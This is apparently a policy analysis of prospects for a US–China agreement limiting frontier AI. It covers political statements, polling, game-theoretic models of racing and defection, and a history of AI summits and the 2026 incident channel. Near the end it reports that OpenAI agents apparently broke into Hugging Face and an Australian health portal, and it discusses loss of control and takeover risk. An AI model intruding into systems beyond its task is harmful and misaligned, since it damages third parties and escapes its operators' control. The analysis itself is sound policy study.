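President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*), and said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

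Trump's government was less dismissive of AI guardrails in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. At the end of September, he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies. In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

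Trump's language changed somewhat in November. In Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Republic World's *'Looking Forward to Historic Trilateral'*. But after meeting Xi, he announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd reported both sets of remarks.

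These statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump objects to rules from international bodies and to rules that cost a lot, so he could accept a low-cost arrangement made directly with Xi. That could include the lower rungs of the ladder, such as incident reports and shared tests. Limits on training would cost too much to meet his terms, at least while investors expect rapid progress. He has also reversed himself quickly before, so his statements are a better guide to his position in December 2026 than over his remaining two years in office.

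AP reports that Trump sees AI as an engine for the stock market, which suggests that a financial crisis might move him to accept limits. An intrusion that embarrasses two companies does not affect share prices, whereas an AI failure that froze markets would make inaction more expensive than action. It would also resemble the crisis of 2007–08, the case in which governments acted most decisively. A slow loss of human control with no visible economic damage would not create this pressure, even if it were far more dangerous.

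### A new Congress

Congress had no consensus on AI in mid-September, before the elections, and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers, and from January 2027 they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Hashim thinks the scale of their election defeat makes Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign the bill. An approval requirement would be a real limit because officials could refuse to let a model be released.

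National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious. Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A treaty would need the same number of Republican senators. Measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, have the best odds.

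The incidents have so far prompted more questions than rules. Leading House Democrats asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the request isn't legally binding. Even the creation of a special committee on AI is uncertain. Lau and colleagues say some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

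A strong American law might make an agreement with China more attractive. Once American companies bear the cost of testing and approval, they have a reason to want Chinese competitors to bear it too, and their lobbyists may start asking for an agreement instead of warning against one. But the cost could also strengthen the argument that the law should be repealed because China hasn't adopted a similar one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether Beijing has offered anything by then.

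Trump's term runs until January 2029. If the point of no return comes in 2027 or 2028, as forecasts with shorter timelines suggest, his willingness to accept limits matters more than any successor's. The election has made domestic rules much more likely, but it has done less to raise the chance of an international deal, which only a president can negotiate.

### What voters want

An NBC exit poll in November found that more than half of voters gave AI and data centres heavy weight in their choice of candidate. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called both topics a crucial or major factor. The poll did not measure which policies voters preferred. It also combined two issues, so it does not separate voters angry about a nearby data centre from those who fear losing control of superintelligence. Hashim doubts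 that AI decided many votes outside certain local races.

Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. If that happened, local politics would slow American AI more than any diplomatic proposal has. But these limits wouldn't bind China, and companies could build some of the capacity elsewhere.

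Gallup asked about the trade-off more directly in the spring of 2025. Of just over 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question didn't mention China or the economic cost of slower development, and support would probably fall if it did. It was also about keeping rules in general, not about much stronger measures such as putting inspectors in data centres.

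The Chinese public seems more optimistic. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 40% in Canada. Online surveys in China mostly reach educated people in cities, and this one included no question about limits. Still, Guest assumed public alarm in both countries when making the 40% estimate, and these results don't suggest that China is close to it. Its leaders can act without public pressure, but they would then be imposing a burden that few people had asked for.

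### What Chinese leaders say about control

Xi has raised human control of AI with Trump at least twice. He urged safeguards and human control at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

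Chinese officials and scientists raised this concern before the incidents of 2026. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. In 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Western researchers signed a statement in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

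It is hard to know how much Beijing would give up for any of this. A country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint, since a slowdown at the frontier gives it time to catch up. "Human control" is vague enough to cover a ban on autonomous weapons, protection against runaway systems, and the Communist Party's authority over what chatbots tell people. In Ding's comparison, safety is a way to go faster.

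But the statements do make it easier for a Chinese negotiator to accept a safety agreement without seeming to give in to Washington. A better sign of willingness would be an offer that requires a sacrifice from China, such as letting inspectors see how its models are trained. Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse such inspections.

### Why a government might refuse

Some people, including Trump, oppose limits because they think the danger is exaggerated. Others accept that there is some danger but still have reasons to refuse limits.

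Opponents of limits can point to the benefits the world would give up. If advanced AI speeds up medical research, a delay of several years means that people die of diseases it would have helped to cure. Poorer countries would lose too, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that many of them put access to AI ahead of strict rules. The size of the loss is very uncertain. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years, which Wilkinson and colleagues cite as one of the most conservative estimates. On that figure, a one-year delay would leave output roughly 0.05% lower each year. Those who expect far larger gains usually expect far more powerful systems, which are also the ones most likely to be dangerous, so a high estimate of the benefits doesn't settle the argument for either side.

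Bessent raises this objection on security grounds, arguing that the best defence against dangerous foreign models is for American labs to stay at the frontier. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. Staying at the frontier offers much less protection if the strongest model is itself the problem, as it was at Hugging Face.

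Distrust of international authority also has a serious basis. A world body with the power to forbid computation would answer to no electorate, and governments would find it hard to abolish if it made mistakes. Even Wilkinson and colleagues, who want more coordination, describe UN processes as at risk of settling on the lowest common denominator. The United States can also regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains from an agreement only what China would concede. But these are mainly arguments against a global regulator, which two governments would not create by inspecting each other under a short agreement.

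The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. A cap on training tends to preserve existing leads, and the companies now asking for a slowdown are among the leaders. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies call some of the warnings self-serving. Officials who approve training runs would also decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and a government could use that authority against its opponents. Supporters of limits reply that an unrestricted race concentrates power too. Trump himself says that "whoever wins SI wins", and if he is right, the race would end with power concentrated in one country, or even one company. To persuade people who worry about concentrated power, an agreement would need clear limits on what inspectors and licensing officials may do, and an expiry date would help.

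## When the United States and China would each gain from keeping a deal

A government can want limits on AI and still break an agreement that imposes them if it expects to gain more by racing in secret. A deal will last only if each side expects to do better by keeping it than by cheating. That depends mostly on how much each government values winning the race and how likely it thinks the race is to end in disaster.

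### Two games

People who think an agreement is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs below to argue against them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) The first number in each cell is the payoff to the United States, and the second is the payoff to China. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their size.

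| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. So both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

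The main alternative is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has this structure.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

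If China holds back, the United States now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 11% likely to do so. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 50%.

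The games differ in whether racing alone beats joint restraint. Warnings about the dangers of an all-out race don't change that by themselves, because both sides in a prisoner's dilemma already know that racing together is worse than joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, but racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing alone is now as good as joint restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so their final payoffs are only on the border between the two games.

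A government is in a stag hunt only if it believes that racing would be a mistake even if its rival had stopped. It might believe this because it fears losing control of its own systems, or because it thinks a lead would bring little extra power. Fast detection can also make cheating a mistake, because a cheat races alone only until the other side finds out, and then both race. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the cheat gets 4 for a while and 2 afterwards, which is worse than a steady 3 if the later period counts for more than half of the total.

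Katzke and Futerman give an example of how trust affects the choice. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. It will therefore build. By the same reasoning, a deal that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision.

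An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post calls a treaty "a classic solution to such a coordination problem", since each country fears that regulating alone would help the other. Signing a treaty can solve the problem if it is a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. But if it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by cheating whatever the other does, signing achieves nothing unless the treaty also makes cheating less rewarding.

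### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of when a deal would hold. They had in mind AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, but the model suits any agreement in which each side can detect cheating. It has two equal powers that have already accepted limits. Each can comply or secretly defect. Once one side discovers a violation, it abandons the limits too, and an unrestricted race follows. The model uses these quantities:

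- The agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 2 means that a government values dominance twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control or a war between them.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the side that defects first goes on to win. It is close to 50% if the other side finds out immediately, and higher if the secret lasts.

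Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by defecting if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

The left side is what a defector can expect to get, and the right side is what it already has.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the first defector wins | Value of defecting | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.68 | Yes |
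| 1.5 | 10% | 90% | 1.22 | No |
| 1.5 | 40% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 1.35 | No |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 0.90 | Yes |

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 and 10% reasonable starting values. With those values, the deal holds as long as the first side to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. They think inspections could detect cheating fast enough to keep the chance below 74%. The 10% is partly based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers might have had in mind a future with some coordination, so a race with none should be more dangerous.

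The value of 1.5 for winning is harder to defend. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would value it at about 1. They chose a number between these values, but nobody has measured either government's attitude.

The value of winning is also the input that matters most, because the three inputs are multiplied together and it has the widest plausible range. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes defecting ten times as valuable. Going from instant detection to certain victory for the cheater only doubles the value of defecting, and raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40% cuts it by a third. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a deal fails once winning is worth more than about 2.2, and better inspections can't save it, because it fails even if each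 side detects cheating immediately.

Fear of catastrophe can give a government reason to keep a deal even if it is certain to win the race by cheating. If keeping the deal is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0 and winning is worth U(W), the government does better by keeping the deal when P(doom), the chance that cheating leads to catastrophe, is above 1 − 1/U(W). That threshold is 33% when winning is worth 1.5 and 80% when it is worth 5.

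Some of the model's simplifications make deals look more stable than they are. As Aarne and Petrie admit, a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%. A defector with a large lead could also use some of it to slow down and work on safety, which would make cheating more attractive by making catastrophe less likely. And a deal that holds at first may fail years later, because better algorithms let a hidden store of chips do more each year.

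### What rivals learn about each other

Monitoring for cheating could also reveal how capable each side is, and in some circumstances that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster. A team that cuts safety is therefore more likely to win, but disaster is also more likely if it does.

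The result depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the chance of disaster for two teams that each think losing to the other is as bad as a disaster, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. That chance is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team with full information has to cut safety to stay in front if it sees a rival close behind, but can be careful if it is far ahead. Less hostility would also reduce the risk, with the 42% falling to 23% if each team minded losing half as much.

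However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's later *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information about rivals can lower risk as well as raise it, since states that discover they are far apart compete less. Public tests already show roughly how close American and Chinese models are, so inspectors might not reveal much more.

The 2013 model contains no agreement that anyone could break, so its results don't count against inspections. But they are a reason to design inspections so that inspectors learn whether a data centre obeys the rules and little about how good its models are. Otherwise, if the deal collapsed, each side would know how close its rival was in capability.

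### How the American lead changes the bargain

The stability model treats the two powers as equals, but American AI models are about seven months ahead of China's. That gap gives China a reason to want a deal. *Introducing Plan A*, a post about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint AI regime, says that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The United States would give up more, but a deal would let it slow down for longer than its lead alone allows.

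Aarne and Petrie model the choice to join an agreement like the choice to comply with it, except that the two sides start with different chances of winning. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.27 to China, so China gains a great deal by joining and the United States loses slightly. The United States would also expect to gain by joining if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%.

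This assumes the agreement makes the two sides equal. If it froze the American lead instead, China would be more tempted to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a pause of this kind. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a country that pauses has none. If both pause, the leader keeps its better chance of eventually winning.

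By their formulas, in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, two equally matched sides would each keep to a mutual pause only if they thought a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one side leads and has a 73% chance of winning, its threshold drops to 0.4 and the follower's rises to 2.8. The leader has little reason to take risks in a contest it will probably win anyway, while the follower's best chance of winning is to race while the leader waits.

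So the terms of a deal would determine which government was more likely to wreck it. Washington would have more reason to refuse to sign a deal that erased the American lead, while Beijing would have more reason to sign one that preserved it and then cheat.

There is some experimental evidence that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The experimenters had planned to test whether higher risks made people more careful, but the data didn't support this, even though the maximum risk ranged from 10% to 90%. The finding about falling behind is only suggestive, because it came from exploratory analysis and the players were individuals rather than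 governments. If the same were true of states, raising alarm about AI might change behaviour less than the models assume.

Hostility probably matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Paying the other side to agree

When an equal deal leaves the leader slightly worse off, the follower can add something to it, such as concessions on trade. In the example with an 80% American chance of winning, China would need to make the agreement worth just over 1.08 to the United States. If this reduced the value of China's own share by 0.08, that share would still be worth 0.92, far more than the 0.27 China expects from racing.

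The same reasoning applies to a lead of any size. If there is no catastrophe, one side wins, so racing is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) to the two sides together, while the agreement is worth 2. If racing is worth less than 2, some division of the benefits leaves both sides better off than racing. But governments often fail to reach bargains that would help them both, because neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises.

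Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* studies this problem for payments in the other direction, where a leader pays a follower to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager explain that regular cash payments fail because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. The follower expects this and refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and continue racing.

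Sharing technology can work better because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. This help is one of several reasons the rest have not, and some of them rely on an ally's nuclear protection.

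When the rewards for winning are high, this kind of bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The leader has no need to offer anything to a follower too far behind to threaten it, and a follower that has almost caught up presumably has too good a chance of winning to give it up for little in return. A gap of seven months could be in the workable range, but the model measures the gap in units of knowledge, which nobody has converted into months.

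The United States has no obvious concession to offer. If ChinaTalk is right about distillation, Chinese labs already get part of the benefit of technology sharing without giving up anything. Advanced chips would be worth more to Beijing, but China would also need them to cheat, so selling them would raise the chance that cheating succeeded. Congress also wants stricter export controls. Access to finished American models that run in American data centres would be safer, because Washington could withdraw it. But China would then depend on a rival, which it may be trying to avoid.

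### Whether anyone could win

Sceptics think the models that favour a deal undervalue winning. They expect the most advanced AI to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes this view, quotes a typical version: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." A government that believed this might value winning at 5. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a deal would then hold only if the first country to defect had less than a 22% chance of winning. Its chance would be about 50% even if the defection were detected instantly, so the deal would not hold.

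A government can accept that AI is dangerous and still race to develop it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less priority to safety. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate.

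Katzke and Futerman reply that the sceptics' own assumption makes the race unwinnable, because an AI that could overpower every foreign military could also overpower the country that built it. The AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to get so far ahead of every rival system, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Competition would also draw researchers away from that problem and into making AI more capable. Even if the AI obeyed its operators, the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home. American and Chinese leaders therefore both have reasons to fear a victory by their own side.

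In the stability model, this means that U(W) and P(doom) rise together. Even with instant detection, a deal holds only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 33% when winning is worth 3, or 60% when winning is worth 5. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the probability of losing control, so their argument won't persuade an official who accepts that it rises with AI's power but puts it at 20%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, says only that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

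Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that leading in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. The most advanced AI might be able to overwhelm a country with today's systems but not one only a few months behind. A large lead would also be hard to keep, because a rival could steal the leader's model, distil it or sabotage the project. The present gap of seven months is reasonably consistent with their view. Their main worry about this argument is that AI might start to improve itself so fast that a small lead became a large one, though they think this would also make loss of control more likely.

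This second reply seems the more promising one to put to governments, because they can accept it without believing that catastrophe is likely. Lowering the value of winning from 3 to 1.5 helps a deal as much as raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 55%. But officials who expect modest gains from AI may also expect modest dangers, and then see little need for an agreement that restricts their own companies.

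### What the two governments seem to believe

American documents mostly support the sceptics' reading. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Trump's remarks about winning also fit this reading.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), however, China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an earlier study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or known investments that it was racing to build AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53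 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, not the state's, but public evidence wouldn't reveal secret state projects.

Governments' actions may be better evidence of what they believe than their documents are. The US government still licenses some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it were convinced that the winner of the AI race would soon dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers moved between countries and that companies published many of their best models. But they wrote in mid-2025, and the race has intensified since.

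There is less evidence about how much either government fears catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI. But the letters and polls show what experts and the public think, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The new talks with Beijing are better evidence of concern, though neither side has had to give anything up for them so far.

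Even if both governments preferred joint restraint, each would have to believe that the other did too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races because it expects its rival to race can cause the race it feared. A Chinese official who reads the American plans has good reason to expect the United States to race whatever China does. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best reply to a rival that is certain to race is to race as well.

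## What AI diplomacy has produced so far

Each government can judge whether the other would choose restraint partly by what the other has publicly agreed to. Since 2023, states have issued many statements on AI and set up several bodies to discuss it. As of early December 2026, none of these statements or bodies requires any company to stop or delay training a model.

| Result | Date | Parties | Binding? | Limits on development |
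|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | None |
| Seoul safety commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including one from China | No | Each company sets its own |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 (opened for signature) | The US, UK, EU and others, but not China | Only on parties that ratify it | None: most research and development is exempt |
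| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | US and China | No | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 (first meeting) | Nine countries and the EU, including the US but not China | No | None |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US | No | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | None |
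| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | US and China | No | None |
| APEC leaders' text | November 2026 | 21 economies, including the US and China | No | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | November 2026 | US and China, according to Bessent | No | None on training |

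The table covers only two of the four tests for effective coordination, coverage and limits, and no item passes both. It leaves out compliance because these agreements contain almost nothing that a government could disobey, and timing because it is hard to grade for an agreement that sets no limits.

### Four summits

The British government held a summit in November 2023 that produced the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence. This work is useful preparation for negotiating limits, but it places no restrictions on governments or AI developers.

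The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to setting a real limit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to define unacceptable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. But each company chooses its own threshold, and no government enforces the promise. The EU and 27 countries, not including China, also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the following summit, but that summit produced none.

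The organisers of the February 2025 summit in Paris put more weight on investment and access. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States did endorse the declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later, which mostly concerned access to AI, skills and economic benefits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

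The summits regained American support as their agendas shifted away from the dangers that prompted the first one. A future host could put safety back on the agenda, but the summits have no procedure for making their declarations binding.

### A convention, a panel and a network

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires its parties to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. The United States signed it under President Biden but hasn't ratified it.

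The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Training a frontier model usually counts as such research, so even if the United States and China both ratified the treaty, their companies could go on training larger models much as before.

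The UN has many more members. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern AI. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body deals with military AI. The Assembly scheduled Global Dialogue meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, each ending in a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated decision. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against.

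The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every member state. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on AI in September 2026, but the briefing created no obligations. The United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council could limit frontier AI only if both had already agreed.

The network of AI safety institutes does more technical work. Its members have tested models together and compared their methods, which could eventually help inspectors agree on what a test result means. But China isn't a member. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and give poorer countries more access to AI. The Trump administration seems very unlikely to join such a body. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control"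 for AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under Biden. That November in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. Both countries probably comply, though neither can verify that the other does. The statement probably changed little, because neither country was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

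Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build what Chinese officials call a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", which gave later talks a political framework. AI talks followed in September, in a round of trade negotiations that also covered tariff cuts and a proposed trade council. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described the AI talks as the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

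Bessent can discuss AI, chips and tariffs with the same Chinese officials, which makes it easier to offer concessions on one in return for another. But a trade dispute could stop the AI talks, and trade negotiators are unlikely to have the technical knowledge to define a dangerous training run.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and the US government published a fact sheet the next day. According to Stan, it announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

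Xinhua's account of the White House talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), overlaps with the fact sheet on the dialogue. Xi said the two countries could continue talking about AI's risks and benefits and should jointly prevent its misuse. He also wanted each country to develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other, which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. The account gives no date for another round and doesn't mention an incident channel.

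That omission may mean little, because Xinhua was summarising the leaders' conversation, while the White House was listing what officials had negotiated. China confirmed the dialogue afterwards. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson expressed willingness on 29 September to maintain exchanges. The spokesperson described the dialogue as one on AI, although the White House had announced that both sides would use the term "super intelligence".

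### What the September deal leaves open

Neither account describes how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted at the time that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA raised further questions, and the two governments would need to settle at least these points:

- **The threshold:** how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other.
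- **Reporting by companies:** whether developers must tell their own government about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both countries need such rules before the channel can work.
- **Staff:** which office sends and receives warnings. Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes.
- **Secrets:** how each side protects sensitive information in a warning. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on this.
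- **The dialogue's scope:** whether it can ever discuss limits. Kratsios has said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The threshold for reporting an incident could decide whether either country ever uses the channel. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the intrusion into an Australian government health portal, which Australia blamed on an OpenAI agent. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that rule, Washington might not have had to report either incident.

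Melanie Sisson, his colleague at the Brookings Institution, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a government may admit to an accident but is very unlikely to announce its own attack. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

How quickly a hotline can pass on a warning also depends on the companies. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. A hotline could not have passed on a warning before then.

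### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the round of the dialogue that the White House had promised by November. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026) nor NPR's report (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026) mentions one. The leaders met the deadline if their own conversation counts as an exchange of views.

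Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*. He announced "joint guardrails" in Washington the next day but did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

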